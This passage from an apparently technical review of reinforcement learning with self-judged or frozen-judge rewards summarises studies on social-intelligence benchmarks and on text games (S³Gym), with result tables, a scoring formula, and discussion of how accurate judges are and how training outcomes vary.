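When the judge has neither a rubric nor a correct solution, the gains are less reliable. Ong, Ryan and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), using tasks that require understanding people. IntentQA asks why someone in a video did something, MOSEI asks about a speaker's sentiment, and UR-FUNNY asks whether a clip contains a joke. PrefEval tests whether a model follows preferences that a user revealed earlier in a conversation.

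The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, without using correct answers for the reward. In one baseline, a frozen copy of the policy read the question, the available evidence and one proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. A "Yes" earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The researchers' own method also used a frozen copy, but asked it narrower questions. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three training runs.

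| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Frozen copy's direct verdict | 57.3 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 60.4 ± 2.2 | 46.7 ± 5.2 |
| Frozen copy's evidence tests | 58.5 ± 1.6 | 70.9 ± 1.1 | 69.5 ± 2.2 | 75.4 ± 3.3 |

Direct verdicts raised three scores by 2.0 to 2.5 points and lowered the fourth, on UR-FUNNY, by 2.7. Only the gain on IntentQA is large compared with the variation between runs. The UR-FUNNY score fell even though the researchers used labelled validation questions to choose each run's best checkpoint. The test set has only 224 clips, though, so 2.7 points correspond to about six clips.

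In the second method, the frozen copy compares the different answers that the policy has given to the same question. For each pair, it writes statements that would support one answer over the other, such as "the speaker smiles" for positive over negative sentiment. It then checks each statement against the clip without seeing the answers, and may reply that it can't tell. An answer $a$ receives the score

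$$V(a)=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t\in T^+}z(t)-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t\in T^-}z(t),$$

where $T^+$ contains the $n_+$ statements that support the answer, $T^-$ contains the $n_-$ statements that support its rivals, and $z(t)$ is 1 if the clip bears out statement $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the clip bears out two of three statements for "positive" and one of three for "negative", the scores are +0.33 and −0.33. Only the policy's answers that match the winner earn the reward. How often the policy gave an answer doesn't count, so a common mistake has no advantage over a rare correct answer.

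The gains of 6.1 points on MOSEI and 6.4 on UR-FUNNY were measured against labels. The much larger gain on PrefEval was judged by OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, which also scored IntentQA, using human-written references for both. Ong and colleagues suggest that PrefEval leaves more room for improvement because the untrained policy scored low, and that its evidence is easier to check because the user's preference often appears in the text. The trained policy did about as well on PrefEval as the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size.

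The judge's weights stayed frozen, but it wrote new statements for the policy's latest answers. In single runs, PrefEval accuracy was 77.8% with new statements and 46.6% with the same statements throughout. On MOSEI, where the possible answers never change, the difference was only 2.3 points. A frozen judge can therefore keep up with a changing policy if it updates its statements, at least on tasks like PrefEval.

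### Weak verdicts that still carry a signal

The verdicts behind these gains were often wrong. When Ong and colleagues used one statement per question, the winning answer was correct in 56% of cases on UR-FUNNY and 54% on MOSEI, barely better than chance. With twelve statements, it was correct in 66% and 69% of cases. A judge that is right 66% of the time still provides about a third of a perfect judge's signal, which can be enough to learn from unless its errors keep favouring the same kind of answer.

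Some errors persisted because the same frozen weights wrote and checked every statement. When the direct verdict ranked a wrong answer above a correct one, the evidence tests, which asked narrower questions, corrected the order in 43% of cases on UR-FUNNY and 50% on MOSEI.

Wu and colleagues checked their self-judge against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which repeated 200 of the policy's comparisons every ten training steps. The two judges' agreement, measured by macro F1, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7. Macro F1 averages a score for each of the two possible choices, balancing missed and false picks, so random choices would score about 0.5. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat while the policy's results on the test suites continued to improve.

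The decline may mean that the live judge became less accurate as the policy changed, or that the attempts became harder to compare. Agreement with another language model doesn't distinguish between these explanations or reveal mistakes that both models make. The risk was limited here because the tests still supplied most of the reward. In the medical runs of Zhang and colleagues, where no program checked the answers, a live judge that became less accurate could have changed the whole reward.

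### Scoring one's own moves

Games allow a self-judge's accuracy to be measured on every move, because a program computes the true reward. In *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, played seven text-based games and, with each move, predicted the immediate reward it would earn. The researchers hid the true rewards from the models and compared them with the predictions on 116,117 moves. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted whether a move would earn anything.

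| Game | Agreement | Predicted a reward, earned none | Predicted none, earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Nullify (arithmetic puzzle) | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Trust Evolution (cooperate or cheat) | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |

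The high agreement figures are partly misleading. In several of these games most moves earn nothing, so a model that always predicted no reward would also agree with the game most of the time. The direction of the errors is more informative. In five of the seven games, the models were more likely to overrate a move than to underrate it. In the arithmetic experiments of *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, this kind of error did more harm than withheld rewards.

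The self-judges did worst where the reward depended on things they could not easily check. The chess task requires the exact positions of many pieces on a 15-by-15 board, so an answer can look complete and still be wrong. In Trust Evolution, the reward depends on an opponent whose strategy the model can't see. In Snake or Tetris, the effect of a move is immediately visible.

When the models reused their own games as examples or summaries, more accurate predictions did not go with greater improvement at the next test (the correlation was −0.01). The researchers conclude that recognising a good move is not enough to learn from it. They may be right, but each test consisted of only three games, so noise in the scores could have hidden a real relationship.

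Shi and colleagues also trained a model on its own judgements. Over 19 rounds, Qwen3-8B played the games, scored its own moves and learned from them. They kept high-scoring moves in the training examples and removed low-scoring moves or replaced them with corrected ones. The updated model supplied the scores in later rounds. The game programs scored the final results, so no language model could inflate them.

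The results ranged from a large gain to a large loss, depending on the game. In Trust Evolution, the model's score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and was above 0 in 18 of the 19 rounds. Its score improved slightly in chess and occasionally in Snake, and stayed at zero in Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed at 6 after every later one, which suggests that the model had settled into a single way of playing.

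These outcomes don't match the accuracy figures. The seven models judged Plants vs. Zombies most accurately and Trust Evolution second worst, yet Qwen3-8B collapsed on Plants vs. Zombies and improved most on Trust Evolution. The comparison is indirect because Qwen3-8B was not among the seven. The experiment also has no control run trained on the true rewards, so it is unclear whether bad verdicts caused the collapse. The training games had easier rules than the tests, and Plants vs. Zombies also had a smaller battlefield in training, so a policy could have learned habits that worked only in training.
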